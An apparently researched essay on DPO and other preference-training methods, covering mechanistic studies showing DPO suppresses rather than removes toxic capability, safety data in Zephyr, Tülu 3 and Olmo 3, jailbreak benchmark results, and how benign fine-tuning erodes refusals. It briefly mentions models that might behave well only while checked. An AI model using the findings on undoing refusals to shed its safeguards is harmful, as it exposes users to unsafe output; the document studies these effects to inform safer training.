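Even when DPO reduces harmful output, it may leave the underlying ability in place. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

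They then looked at the model's neurons, units that switch on for certain patterns in the hidden state and add a fixed list of numbers to it. Some neurons' additions made swear words and insults more likely. DPO left those additions almost unchanged, but it made many tiny changes in earlier layers that shifted the hidden state so that these neurons switched on less. When the researchers made just seven of them ten times more sensitive, toxicity returned to 0.458, and the model wrote as fluently as before.

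Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found this account incomplete. In four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 Medium, they set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. In Llama, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, but changing the 256 most toxic neurons alone lowered it only to 0.488.

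The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Nearly half of them moved towards toxicity, but the others outweighed them. A developer therefore can't check the result by inspecting a handful of neurons. Both studies still found that DPO barely changes the weights. *MetaSteer* (2026) similarly describes DPO as roughly adding one fixed direction to the hidden state.

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared DPO with five other methods on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, all trained on UltraFeedback. They tested how well a linear classifier could tell chosen from rejected answers using the model's hidden state. The classifier did better after KTO and GRPO than on the original model, and about the same after PPO and SimPO. It did worse after DPO and ORPO on Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3.

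With DPO, scores on the chat benchmark MT-Bench rose only slightly, from 6.33 to 6.45 for Llama and from 7.35 to 7.39 for Qwen, so the internal change was not visible in chat quality. That change is not evidence that the models became less safe, because the training data did not cover safety and the researchers did not test whether the change affects behaviour.

### What a small team has to measure

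A falling loss shows only that the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected answers has widened, so a team has to test safety separately. The log-probabilities that TRL records can't replace such a test, because the chosen answers became less likely both in the run where the model came to refuse less often and in the filtered run where it came to refuse more often.

The basic test is to give the model the same harmful requests before and after DPO, leaving out any used in training, and compare the refusal rates. A hundred requests are enough to detect drops as large as those in the Llama and Gemma experiments, which were 41 and 26 percentage points, because the sampling error on each rate is only about five points.

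The team also needs a set of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. *DOG-DPO* (2026) uses 250 safe prompts from a test called XSTest and counts a partial refusal as half a refusal. Over-refusal is a risk when the chosen answers are all short refusals. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that such pairs teach a narrow habit of refusing, and favors chosen answers that are safe, informative and close to what the model would naturally write.

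The team should repeat both tests after every further round of training, because *When Do Model Internals Help?* also found that safety gained through DPO can deteriorate when someone later fine-tunes the model on harmless data.

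## Did safe behaviour spread along with the method?

Safe behaviour spread only where developers chose to train for it. Other developers could have picked up three things from the large laboratories: a training algorithm, the data and written standards that define safe conduct, and the behaviour of the finished models. The algorithm spread fast because anyone can download TRL and run DPO. Safety data was also public, but some popular projects left it out, and openly trained models now vary widely in how often they refuse harmful requests.

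### Zephyr's choice

The Hugging Face team behind Zephyr called itself H4, for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy". But in the Zephyr paper, Tunstall and colleagues write that they were mainly concerned with helpfulness and did not consider whether the model produces harmful outputs or gives illegal advice. Zephyr learned entirely from text and ratings produced by other models, and they thought synthetic data for safety would be harder to curate, so they left the problem to future work.

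The Zephyr team also removed some safe behaviour that the data already contained. According to Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β*, removing the datasets' "in-built alignment" raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful, but also made it likely to write problematic text when prompted to. GPT-3.5 Turbo had written the UltraChat conversations, so some of the caution that OpenAI had trained into it probably carried over into them by accident, before the Zephyr team filtered it out.

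The model card recommends Zephyr for education and research only, although its MIT licence allows almost any use. The card doesn't give the size of the gain from the filtering, but a gain on MT-Bench is unsurprising. The benchmark covers eight areas, such as writing, coding and mathematics, and none of them tests whether a model declines a harmful request. A team that picks its data by MT-Bench score therefore has some reason to drop examples of refusals and none to keep them.

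DPO also works on preference pairs about safety, but Zephyr's pairs came from UltraFeedback, which does not cover harmlessness.

### Tülu 3 adds the safety data

A year later the Allen Institute used a version of the same algorithm that corrects for length, and made safety one of its goals. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists 110,983 prompts on safety and related refusals among the 939,344 used for supervised fine-tuning, or 12%. For DPO the share was 15%, or 63,695 of 425,145 prompts, though no single model used all of those.

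The prompts came from three datasets. CoCoNot contains requests that a model should not simply go along with, including incomplete or unanswerable ones. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix contain both harmful and harmless requests, and include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model out of refusing. Where the original answers came from weak models, the team had GPT-4o write new ones, so this open project's standard of safe behaviour also came partly from OpenAI.

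To test the effect of the safety data, the team fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model again without it. The average score on six safety tests was 93.1 with the data and 74.7 without. The average of the other eleven scores, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and chat, was 57.1 with the data and 56.5 without. The team's results showed no measurable sign, at this stage of Tülu 3's training, of the "alignment tax" that had worried OpenAI's InstructGPT team.

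Two other public recipes for fine-tuning Llama 3 8B scored much lower on the same tests. RLHFlow scored 43.5 and MAmmoTH2, which specialises in reasoning, scored 47.8. These models started from the same or nearly the same base as Tülu 3, so most of the gap must come from what their developers trained them on.

The table shows how the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 changed over its three stages of training, with Meta's chat version of the same base model for comparison. Higher scores are better throughout.

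| Safety test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 after SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 82.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 86.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 78.8 | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
| Do Anything Now | 45.0 | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 65.6 | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| XSTest | 92.7 | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| Average | 75.2 | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

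The model's safety score was highest after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then lowered it by 5.9 points, even though the training data included safety prompts, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction-following lowered it by another 1.7. More than half of the total drop came from Do Anything Now, a set of 300 jailbreaks. The final model still refused nearly all of the plainly worded harmful requests in HarmBench.

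The XSTest score rose instead. XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, so a model loses points for needless refusals as well as for harmful answers. Since the model refused slightly less on the other tests, its gain on XSTest probably came from answering more of the safe prompts. Part of the fall in the average may therefore be a side effect of reducing needless refusals, though that doesn't justify the jailbreak results.

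The larger versions' scores also fell, from 94.4 after fine-tuning to 88.3 at the end of training for the 70-billion-parameter model, and from 87.7 to 86.7 for the 405-billion-parameter model. The finished models scored roughly 10 points above Meta's own chat versions at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and level with them at 405 billion.

These scores probably overstate Tülu 3's safety somewhat. For every other skill, the team set aside tests that it did not look at during development, but it set none aside for safety. Two of the six safety tests also come from the same projects as the training data. The team removed training prompts that overlapped with the tests, but prompts of the same style remained.

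### Safety training in 2025 and 2026

The Allen Institute carried on with Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues included about 90,000 safety prompts in the fine-tuning data for the 7-billion-parameter Think model, or 4% of the total, on top of the 6% share in its DPO data. The institute's average safety scores by stage were:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
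| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

DPO lowered safety in the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model and raised it slightly in the other two, so its effect in a mixed recipe follows no general rule.

The Think model scored far below the Instruct model of the same size on safety, but some of its rivals did much worse. OpenThinker3 7B, an open reasoning model, scored 31.6, and NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron 7B scored 30.3. All three scored around 95 on the MATH benchmark. Ettinger and colleagues took much of the Think model's mathematics and coding data from OpenThoughts3, the collection used to train OpenThinker3, and added safety data. The models also differ in their base models and later training, so the safety data may not account for the whole gap.

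The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct scored 87.6, higher than three other ordinary chat models of about its size. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B scored 78.4, IBM's Granite 3.3 8B 74.3 and the Swiss open model Apertus 8B 71.1.

Small teams have also used DPO to add safety in languages that the large developers neglect. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a project on Hausa, which is spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger. One model, fine-tuned on the project's best safety examples, refused 40.5% of harmless prompts and gave helpful answers to only 18%. After DPO on pairs of answers, with a proper refusal preferred over a harmful answer, it refused 11% of harmless prompts and still refused every harmful one. However, its refusals became less fluent. Fine-tuning had trained the model to refuse in good Hausa, but DPO rewards only the difference between two answers,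 so it did not reinforce that fluency.

Developers can also target needless refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes multilingual DPO data for Apertus 8B in which each harmless prompt has a helpful answer as the chosen response and a refusal as the rejected one. If the model had not already refused, the researchers made it write a refusal to complete the pair. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) tracks refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts through fine-tuning and DPO.

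### Community models and their parents

Most people who train an open model start from a chat model that a company has already made fairly safe, rather than from a raw base model, and adapt it to their own purpose. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) measured how this affects safety. They took public models on Hugging Face descended from Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 1.7B, and compared each with the company's own chat version on 15 benchmarks.

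The table shows the average number of points lost, so a negative number is an improvement. The study's Llama average includes Meta's raw base model, which is not a community model. The second column leaves it out.

| | Eight Llama models | Seven, without the raw base | Four Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.9 | 3.1 | −0.7 |
| Refusing to assist cyberattacks | 4.8 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Answering harmless requests | −2.6 | −2.4 | 20.1 |
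| Knowledge and reasoning | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.2 |

On average, the community models lost more ability than safety. The Qwen models refused many more harmless requests but did not become less safe overall.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. Vikhr-Instruct scored 6 points higher on safety than Meta's chat model. Aegis-SFT-DPO scored 14 points lower on safety and 30 points lower on cyberattacks, close to the raw base model, although its name suggests it was trained with DPO. A Qwen model for calling software functions gained 18 points on safety but lost 30 on harmless requests, so it may simply have been refusing more requests of all kinds.

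The eleven community models are a small sample and were not chosen at random. Han and Takahashi preferred well-documented models and included some that had been deliberately made unsafe. The same tools can train safe behaviour into a model or out of it. The figures show that a model's ancestry is a poor guide to its safety, but they can't be used to estimate what share of all community models is unsafe.

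Larger models can change just as much. Lambert and colleagues tested Nemotron, a version of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct that NVIDIA had trained further. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 66.1%, twice that of the original, but its average safety score was 69.0, against 76.5 for the original. Nemotron did slightly better on plain harmful requests, but its score on the Do Anything Now jailbreaks fell from 80.0 to 36.3. Hermes 3 70B, which Nous Research trained from Meta's raw base model, averaged 57.9 on safety.

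*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 72 models in the role of a robot carer. The median violation rate was 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for the 26 proprietary ones. The open-weight group isn't limited to community models, and the models differ in size and age, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of amateur modifications. Age matters, since OpenAI's old proprietary model GPT-3.5 Turbo had a violation rate of 93.3%.

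### Losing refusals by accident

A developer can weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran something close to the Zephyr recipe on a small scale. They took a partly trained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned it on instruction data that included safety examples, and then ran DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The share of harmful requests the model refused fell by 32 percentage points, averaged over three tests.

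The drop was 12 points on AdvBench, whose requests are blatantly harmful, and 52 points on the unsafe half of XSTest. Nothing in UltraFeedback's pairs rewards the model for continuing to refuse, so the drop could have happened without likelihood displacement.

Reinforcement learning, like DPO, also reduced refusals. When the researchers used it to teach the fine-tuned model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the model's refusals fell by 17 points.

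Lu and colleagues mainly asked whether two models that behave alike after fine-tuning can still react differently to further training because of what each read last in pretraining. They measured this by how often the models refused harmful requests. One model finished pretraining with 500 million tokens of ordinary web text, and its refusals fell by 32 points under DPO. Another finished with the same amount of text about harmful requests and how to criticise bad answers to them, and its refusals fell by 24. The second model had refused no more often than the first after fine-tuning, so a test at that point would have missed the difference. It also refused more harmless prompts and scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability. The protection shrank to about half a point when the researchers gave the same text to a model that had already read 4 trillion tokens, so that amount of text would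 do little to protect a mature model.

Plain fine-tuning on harmless data has a similar effect in larger models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each version was trained on one of five ordinary datasets. Two language models judged whether its answers to 288 harmful requests complied, and they almost always agreed.

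In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 points. Whether it rose this much depended on the kind of training data. It did in 81 of the 90 versions trained on the three datasets of general instructions with helpful answers, but in only 3 of the 48 trained on the two datasets of school maths problems and medical exam questions.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before this training. After training on the general instructions, it complied with 34% to 59% when LoRA was used and 54% to 84% when all its weights were trained. LoRA's smaller changes preserved more of the model's refusals, but not enough to rely on. Three runs that differed only in their random seed typically ended 5 points apart, and in one case 26, so a team that tests one run and releases another may badly misjudge the released model's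 safety.

Specialised data can still make a model less safe. In the same study, the maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo 2 13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after LoRA training on the same problems. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, those problems had left that model's refusals intact, so the outcome evidently depends on training settings as well as data.

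Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models still represented harmful requests differently from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier to separate the two by each original model's hidden state, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the classifier was right at least 97.7% of the time in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, however, it typically missed 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. The information that a request was harmful was still in the model, but it had less effect on the answer.

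This makes repair look somewhat easier, because a developer may not have to teach the distinction again. Han and Takahashi tried such a repair without any training. They used the company's chat model to compute a small change to the weights, then added it to all of that model's descendants. Average safety in the Llama group rose by 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 it had lost. The change also improved safety in the Qwen group, but with a sharper trade-off against needless refusals and general ability.

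### Who decides whether a model is safe

All of these tests measure whether a model declines harmful requests from a user. Alignment research is also concerned with highly capable systems, which might pursue goals their developers never intended or behave well only while someone is checking. Refusal scores are not evidence about either problem. A model could refuse every request in HarmBench and still be untrustworthy when working by itself on a long task, and none of the experiments above tested for this. At most, open developers gained a way to train chatbots to respond more appropriately to users.

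Even so, the safety gains are worth having, and there is a good case that cheap tools helped produce them. The Hausa project would very likely not have existed if it had needed a PPO cluster and a large annotation contract. With Tülu 3, the non-profit Allen Institute beat Meta on safety starting from Meta's own base model, and it published the data for others to reuse. Research has gained as well. Lu and colleagues needed a partly pretrained model, which the Allen Institute had released, and Cao and colleagues needed chat models whose weights they could train and inspect. Outsiders could not have done either experiment on a model they could reach only through its owner's interface.

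The case against is that developers can use the method and tools without adding safety data. Zephyr's developers disclosed the problem and released the model anyway. Many hobbyists presumably never consider it, and those who adapt a company's chat model may assume that its refusals will survive. Cheap training makes both good and careless choices more common, and I know of no count showing which has grown faster. The experiments show that ordinary helpfulness data often weakens refusals unless someone adds safety data and checks the result.

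Someone other than the developer can require the safety check only if they control the training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on harmless instructions. They could train GPT-4o mini only through OpenAI's service. Unlike the open models, it became slightly less harmful on average, though the results varied considerably between runs. The researchers attribute this improvement to safeguards in OpenAI's service, whose training log recorded a safety evaluation.

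## Was it the fall in cost that made preference training spread?

The fall in cost was only part of the reason. It made preference training possible for small teams, but it doesn't explain when they took it up. Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023, but for about five months nobody released a notable model trained with it. Its use grew quickly that autumn, once developers also had cheap AI labels, a strong small base model and settings that worked. In 2025, developers quickly copied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), even though it takes far more computing than DPO.

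### Five months of little use

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI releases the first code for RLHF on language models |
| December 2022 | Three open libraries offer PPO: TRL, trlX and RL4LMs |
| May 2023 | The DPO paper appears |
| July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2 |
| August 2023 | Tutorials on DPO are in circulation |
| September 2023 | Mistral releases Mistral 7B |
| October 2023 | UltraFeedback and Zephyr appear |
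| November 2023 | Tülu 2 takes DPO to 70 billion parameters |

Free software for PPO came before DPO. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an introduction from December 2022, describes trlX as ready for models of 33 billion parameters. But it also says that a typical reward model needed about 50,000 labelled samples, which probably cost more than an academic laboratory could afford, and that Anthropic's was the only large public dataset for a general language model. Lambert recalls that when DPO came out, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF, and most models that people called aligned had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

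Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, explained DPO to practitioners in *RLHF and alternatives* (2023) on 30 August, two months before Zephyr, so the delay was not due to a lack of publicity.

Lambert and colleagues attribute the delay to the learning rate. In their account, the breakthrough models of that autumn all depended on finding a lower one. According to *RLHF progress* in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, Zephyr and Tülu 2 used 5 × 10⁻⁷, while the usual default in machine learning is 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 600 times as high.

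This can't be the full explanation, because Rafailov and colleagues had used a learning rate of one millionth, only twice Zephyr's. Anyone who read their paper closely had nearly the right number from the start. But many teams probably began with the rates they used for supervised fine-tuning, and Zephyr's rate for that stage was 40 times its DPO rate. The DPO abstract, which Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* reproduces, says that the method needs no significant tuning of its settings. A team that believed this had reason to blame a bad model on the method rather than on the learning rate.

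### Cost and its rivals

Latent Space's *RLHF 201* calls DPO the "GPU Poor" version of RLHF, but the algorithm's cost was probably not the main obstacle to preference training. DPO came out in May 2023, yet its use stayed low until October, and some open groups succeeded with the more expensive PPO.

Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) reproduced two well-known RLHF experiments with their open library, *trlX*. Human judges preferred summaries from their 6- and 20-billion-parameter PPO models to those from the fine-tuned versions more than 70% of the time. With LoRA and some layers frozen, PPO on a medium-sized model fit on a single consumer GPU. PPO still took skill, because the results depended heavily on the settings, and finding good ones often required a long search.

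The same library contained an even better test of the cost explanation. By December 2022, five months before the DPO paper, trlX offered implicit language Q-learning (ILQL). Like DPO, ILQL learns from a fixed dataset and so avoids PPO's slow generation. Havrilla and colleagues found that it did slightly worse than PPO with a fraction of the computing. With LoRA, a 6.9-billion-parameter model reached its best reward on Anthropic's helpful dialogues in 58 minutes on 16 GPUs. This took about 15 GPU-hours, less than half the minimum for one Zephyr experiment.

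ILQL was already a cheap way to train on preferences, and free software included it, but most open models still had only supervised fine-tuning. Its drawback was probably that it adds extra output layers to the model and needs its own code to generate text. DPO instead produces an ordinary language model that runs in any standard program.

A second cost explanation, that labels became cheaper, fits the dates much better. Interconnects estimated that a preference dataset broad enough for a good PPO reward model would cost millions of dollars. UltraFeedback replaced human judgements with GPT-4's at a few cents each, and Zephyr appeared in the same month. A year later, Lambert and colleagues still considered UltraFeedback arguably the best preference data in open recipes. But cheap labels also helped PPO. Tunstall and colleagues list Xwin-LM, a family of models trained with PPO on AI feedback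 at about the same time. Its 70-billion-parameter version won 95.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, level with GPT-4 and five points above Zephyr.

Many teams copied Zephyr rather than Xwin-LM, partly because a 7-billion-parameter model like Zephyr is easier to train, and partly because the Zephyr team published its code, data and settings, while Xwin-LM's developers were criticized for giving few details. If a lack of published details had been the obstacle, other teams should have succeeded quickly once they had them, and the Allen Institute did. It used Zephyr's settings for Tülu 2, and its first 70-billion-parameter run worked, which Lambert writes had never happened before in his career. But the institute also used Zephyr's preference data, so its success doesn't separate the effect of the settings from that of the labels.

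Better base models were a smaller reason for the spread. Mistral 7B, released a month before Zephyr, certainly helped it beat much larger models. But Tülu 2 started from Llama 2, which had been available since July, and DPO raised its chat scores at all three sizes. Someone with UltraFeedback and the right learning rate could have done the same that summer.

Chat benchmarks gave developers a visible reason to adopt preference training. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench scored what had been a vague sense that a model was pleasant to use, and DPO on UltraFeedback raised those scores. Tülu 2's largest model gained 5 points on AlpacaEval in its first pass over the preference data, 4 in the second and slightly more in the third. The team kept the third pass "for mostly vibes reasons". Part of the gain may only reflect what GPT-4 tends to rate highly, but developers responded to it. According to Lambert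 and colleagues, preference training had become a minimum requirement for releasing a good model by late 2023.

Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, written that December, credits the breakthrough models' success to data and the search for settings, not the optimizer. It suggests that those models used DPO largely by chance. Starling's developers had also tried DPO, without a significant gain, before settling on online reinforcement learning.

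"Chance" seems too strong, because DPO's simplicity let more people try it, which made it more likely that one of them would find settings that worked. The early users were also mostly people who could not run PPO, as we would expect if the fall in cost made preference training spread. In November 2023, Lambert had not heard of any commercial model behind an API that was trained with DPO, and knew of at least one company that had tried it and given up. Companies that could already run PPO had less to gain from a cheaper substitute.

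### Rogers's five attributes

The sociologist Everett Rogers named five attributes of an innovation that affect how fast people adopt it. Scoring DPO on these attributes at two dates shows what changed during the delay.

| Attribute | DPO in May 2023 | DPO in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage: is it better than what people use now? | Unproven above 6 billion parameters | Higher chat scores from 7 to 70 billion |
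| Compatibility: does it fit people's existing tools and habits? | High, since it trains an ordinary model on existing data formats | High |
| Complexity: how hard is it to understand and use? | Low, with a loss of a few lines | Low, though the learning rate needs care |
| Trialability: can people test it on a small scale? | Fair, with public human comparisons but no proven recipe for chat | High, with a TRL trainer, ready-made AI-labelled pairs and tested settings |
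| Observability: can others see the results? | Low, with no well-known model | High, with models to download and public rankings |

Between May and November, the evidence that DPO worked improved, the method became easier to try, and its results became more visible. The algorithm was already as simple and compatible in May as it was in November, and the computation it required did not change. Interconnects notes that adding it to existing training software took only four to six lines of code.

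PPO scored worse on complexity and trialability because it used several networks, and a newcomer who got a bad result could not easily tell which one had failed. ILQL was cheap but less compatible because it needed special generation code.

These scores are judgements made with the outcome known, and it is easy to find reasons for a method's success afterwards. The framework also has no weights, so it can't predict what happens when a method, such as RLVR, does well on some attributes and badly on others.

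### RLVR spread despite harder infrastructure

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Much of its training used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name the Allen Institute had coined two months earlier when it published its code for the method with Tülu 3. Lambert's *Lecture 5* starts its account with R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone and which learned to reason step by step without example answers.

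DeepSeek used GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In place of PPO's value function, GRPO uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. The advantage of answer i, which says how strongly to reinforce it, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where r is the reward, G is the number of answers in the group and std is the standard deviation. Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem and a program finds that only the first is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

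| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1, correct | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2, wrong | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3, wrong | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4, wrong | 0 | −0.58 |

Training makes the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the other three less likely. If three answers had been correct and one wrong, each correct answer would get +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so the rarer result always gets the larger adjustment.

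If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This happens in about 81% of groups of four when the model solves the problem 5% of the time, and in 12.5% when it solves the problem half the time. Developers therefore often test the prompts first and keep those with a success rate of roughly 20% to 80%. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute also discarded groups whose answers all received the same reward and generated new ones to refill the batch.

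GRPO doesn't need memory for a value function, but it still has to generate every answer it learns from. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, generation took 5 to 14 times as much compute as the updates, and the GPUs doing the updates sat idle about 75% of the time. The Allen Institute spent $226,000 on extended reinforcement learning, about a hundred times the price of one DPO job. If low cost decided which methods spread, RLVR should have spread slowly.

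Open-Reasoner-Zero, the first public dataset and code for an R1-style training run on a base model, appeared on 18 February 2025, 29 days after R1. On 31 March its developers added simpler scripts and a set of 129,000 problems. They used plain PPO with a rule-based reward and no KL penalty, so this early copy did not depend on GRPO's memory saving.

Alibaba's Qwen 3 followed on 29 April, and its larger models were trained with a version of R1's pipeline. Xiaomi's MiMo came out a day later. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 Think did not come out until 20 November. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert explains that the institute had added reasoning to its existing three-stage recipe instead of rebuilding R1's.

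Lambert says reinforcement learning worked by then because training had become more stable, base models from about 2024 onwards were good enough to benefit, and mathematics and code supplied rewards that were hard to cheat. None of these reasons is a fall in the price of computing. Mistral 7B's role also suggested that the base model needs a minimum level of ability, though the evidence for this is stronger for reinforcement learning.

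But the cost of judging answers did fall. RLVR checks answers with a program, which needs no preference labels or reward model and can check a million answers for almost nothing. RLVR needed more GPUs, which anyone with money can rent by the hour, and fewer human judgements, which were slow to collect and hard for small buyers to get. Small trials were also cheap. Li's GRPO run on school maths took less than three hours of GPU time, and the GRPO program on Hugging Face's *TRL* page is about as short as the one for DPO.

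The comparison with DPO is imperfect because by 2025 developers had two more years of experience and better software, including OpenRLHF and veRL. Many of the best-known copies came from companies with large clusters, so they don't show that RLVR reached hobbyists as quickly as DPO had. But they disprove the idea that a training method must be cheaper than the last one to spread. Developers who have the money will pay more when the gain is large and easy to see.

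### Recipes that merge specialist models

The leading open-weight recipes have since become more elaborate. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which Xiaomi introduced with MiMo-V2-Flash around the turn of 2026. Developers use supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to train several specialist models, for example one each for mathematics, code and search. A single student model then learns from all of them.

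The student writes its own answer to a prompt, and the specialist for that subject computes the probability of each token. Training minimises the KL divergence between the student and the specialist. The KL penalty in RLHF is the same quantity, with the reference model in place of the specialist. Suppose the student wrote a token that it had given a probability of 50%. If the specialist gives that token 90%, the log ratio is −0.59 and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it 5%, the log ratio is +2.30 and training makes it less likely. The student therefore gets separate feedback on every token, whereas GRPO with a checker gives one score for the whole answer.

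DeepSeek reached this method in stages. For V3.2, in December 2025, it trained six specialists, fine-tuned one model on their outputs and finished with a mixed GRPO run. For V4, in April 2026, it used more than ten specialists and on-policy distillation. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June, was trained in two rounds of distillation with more than ten teachers. But the method is not universal. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 combines three specialists by fine-tuning on their reasoning text, and the published recipe for Kimi K2.5 doesn't mention distillation from several teachers.

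Lambert and Timbers think the method caught on partly because training one model on mathematics, code and long tasks together eventually improves some skills at the expense of others. Another reason they give is that separate teams can train the specialists at the same time. Lambert says the simple three-stage recipes of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 reflected how many people the Allen Institute could coordinate. Meta's post-training team, by comparison, had about 200 people in late 2024.

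Free software removes only part of the barrier to using these recipes. TRL now includes a stable trainer for on-policy distillation, so one person can run that step, but someone still has to produce ten good teacher models. According to Timbers, DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes with R1, although Olmo 3 kept it. DPO was still cheap when this happened, which is further evidence that large developers choose methods mainly for their results.

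### Does a low alignment tax lead to adoption?

Ouyang and colleagues raised the concern about an alignment tax with InstructGPT. The corresponding hope is that if alignment methods are cheap and don't reduce performance, competition will no longer push developers to skip them. The history of DPO gives this hope some support. Small teams took up a kind of preference training they could afford, and Meta chose DPO for Llama 3 partly because it needed less compute on large models.

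But DPO also raised models' scores on the benchmarks that developers watched, so its spread is weak evidence about whether they would adopt a safety measure that adds little burden but brings no visible gain. The Zephyr team filtered out cautious answers, which raised the model's MT-Bench score. This suggests that even a small loss in performance can matter when the main benchmark measures that loss but not the safety benefit.

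Another objection is that safety filtering belongs outside the model. In November 2023, Lambert wrote that for Tülu 3 and most of his models, any score on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, should be acceptable in the raw weights. He thought filtering belonged in the API or chat service through which people use the model. A developer who agrees has no reason to train for safety, however low the tax is. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the filter.

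Tülu 3, released a year later, did include safety data in its training. The Allen Institute had by then made safety one of its goals. To measure the tax, meaning any loss in the model's other abilities, it removed the safety data from the training mix.
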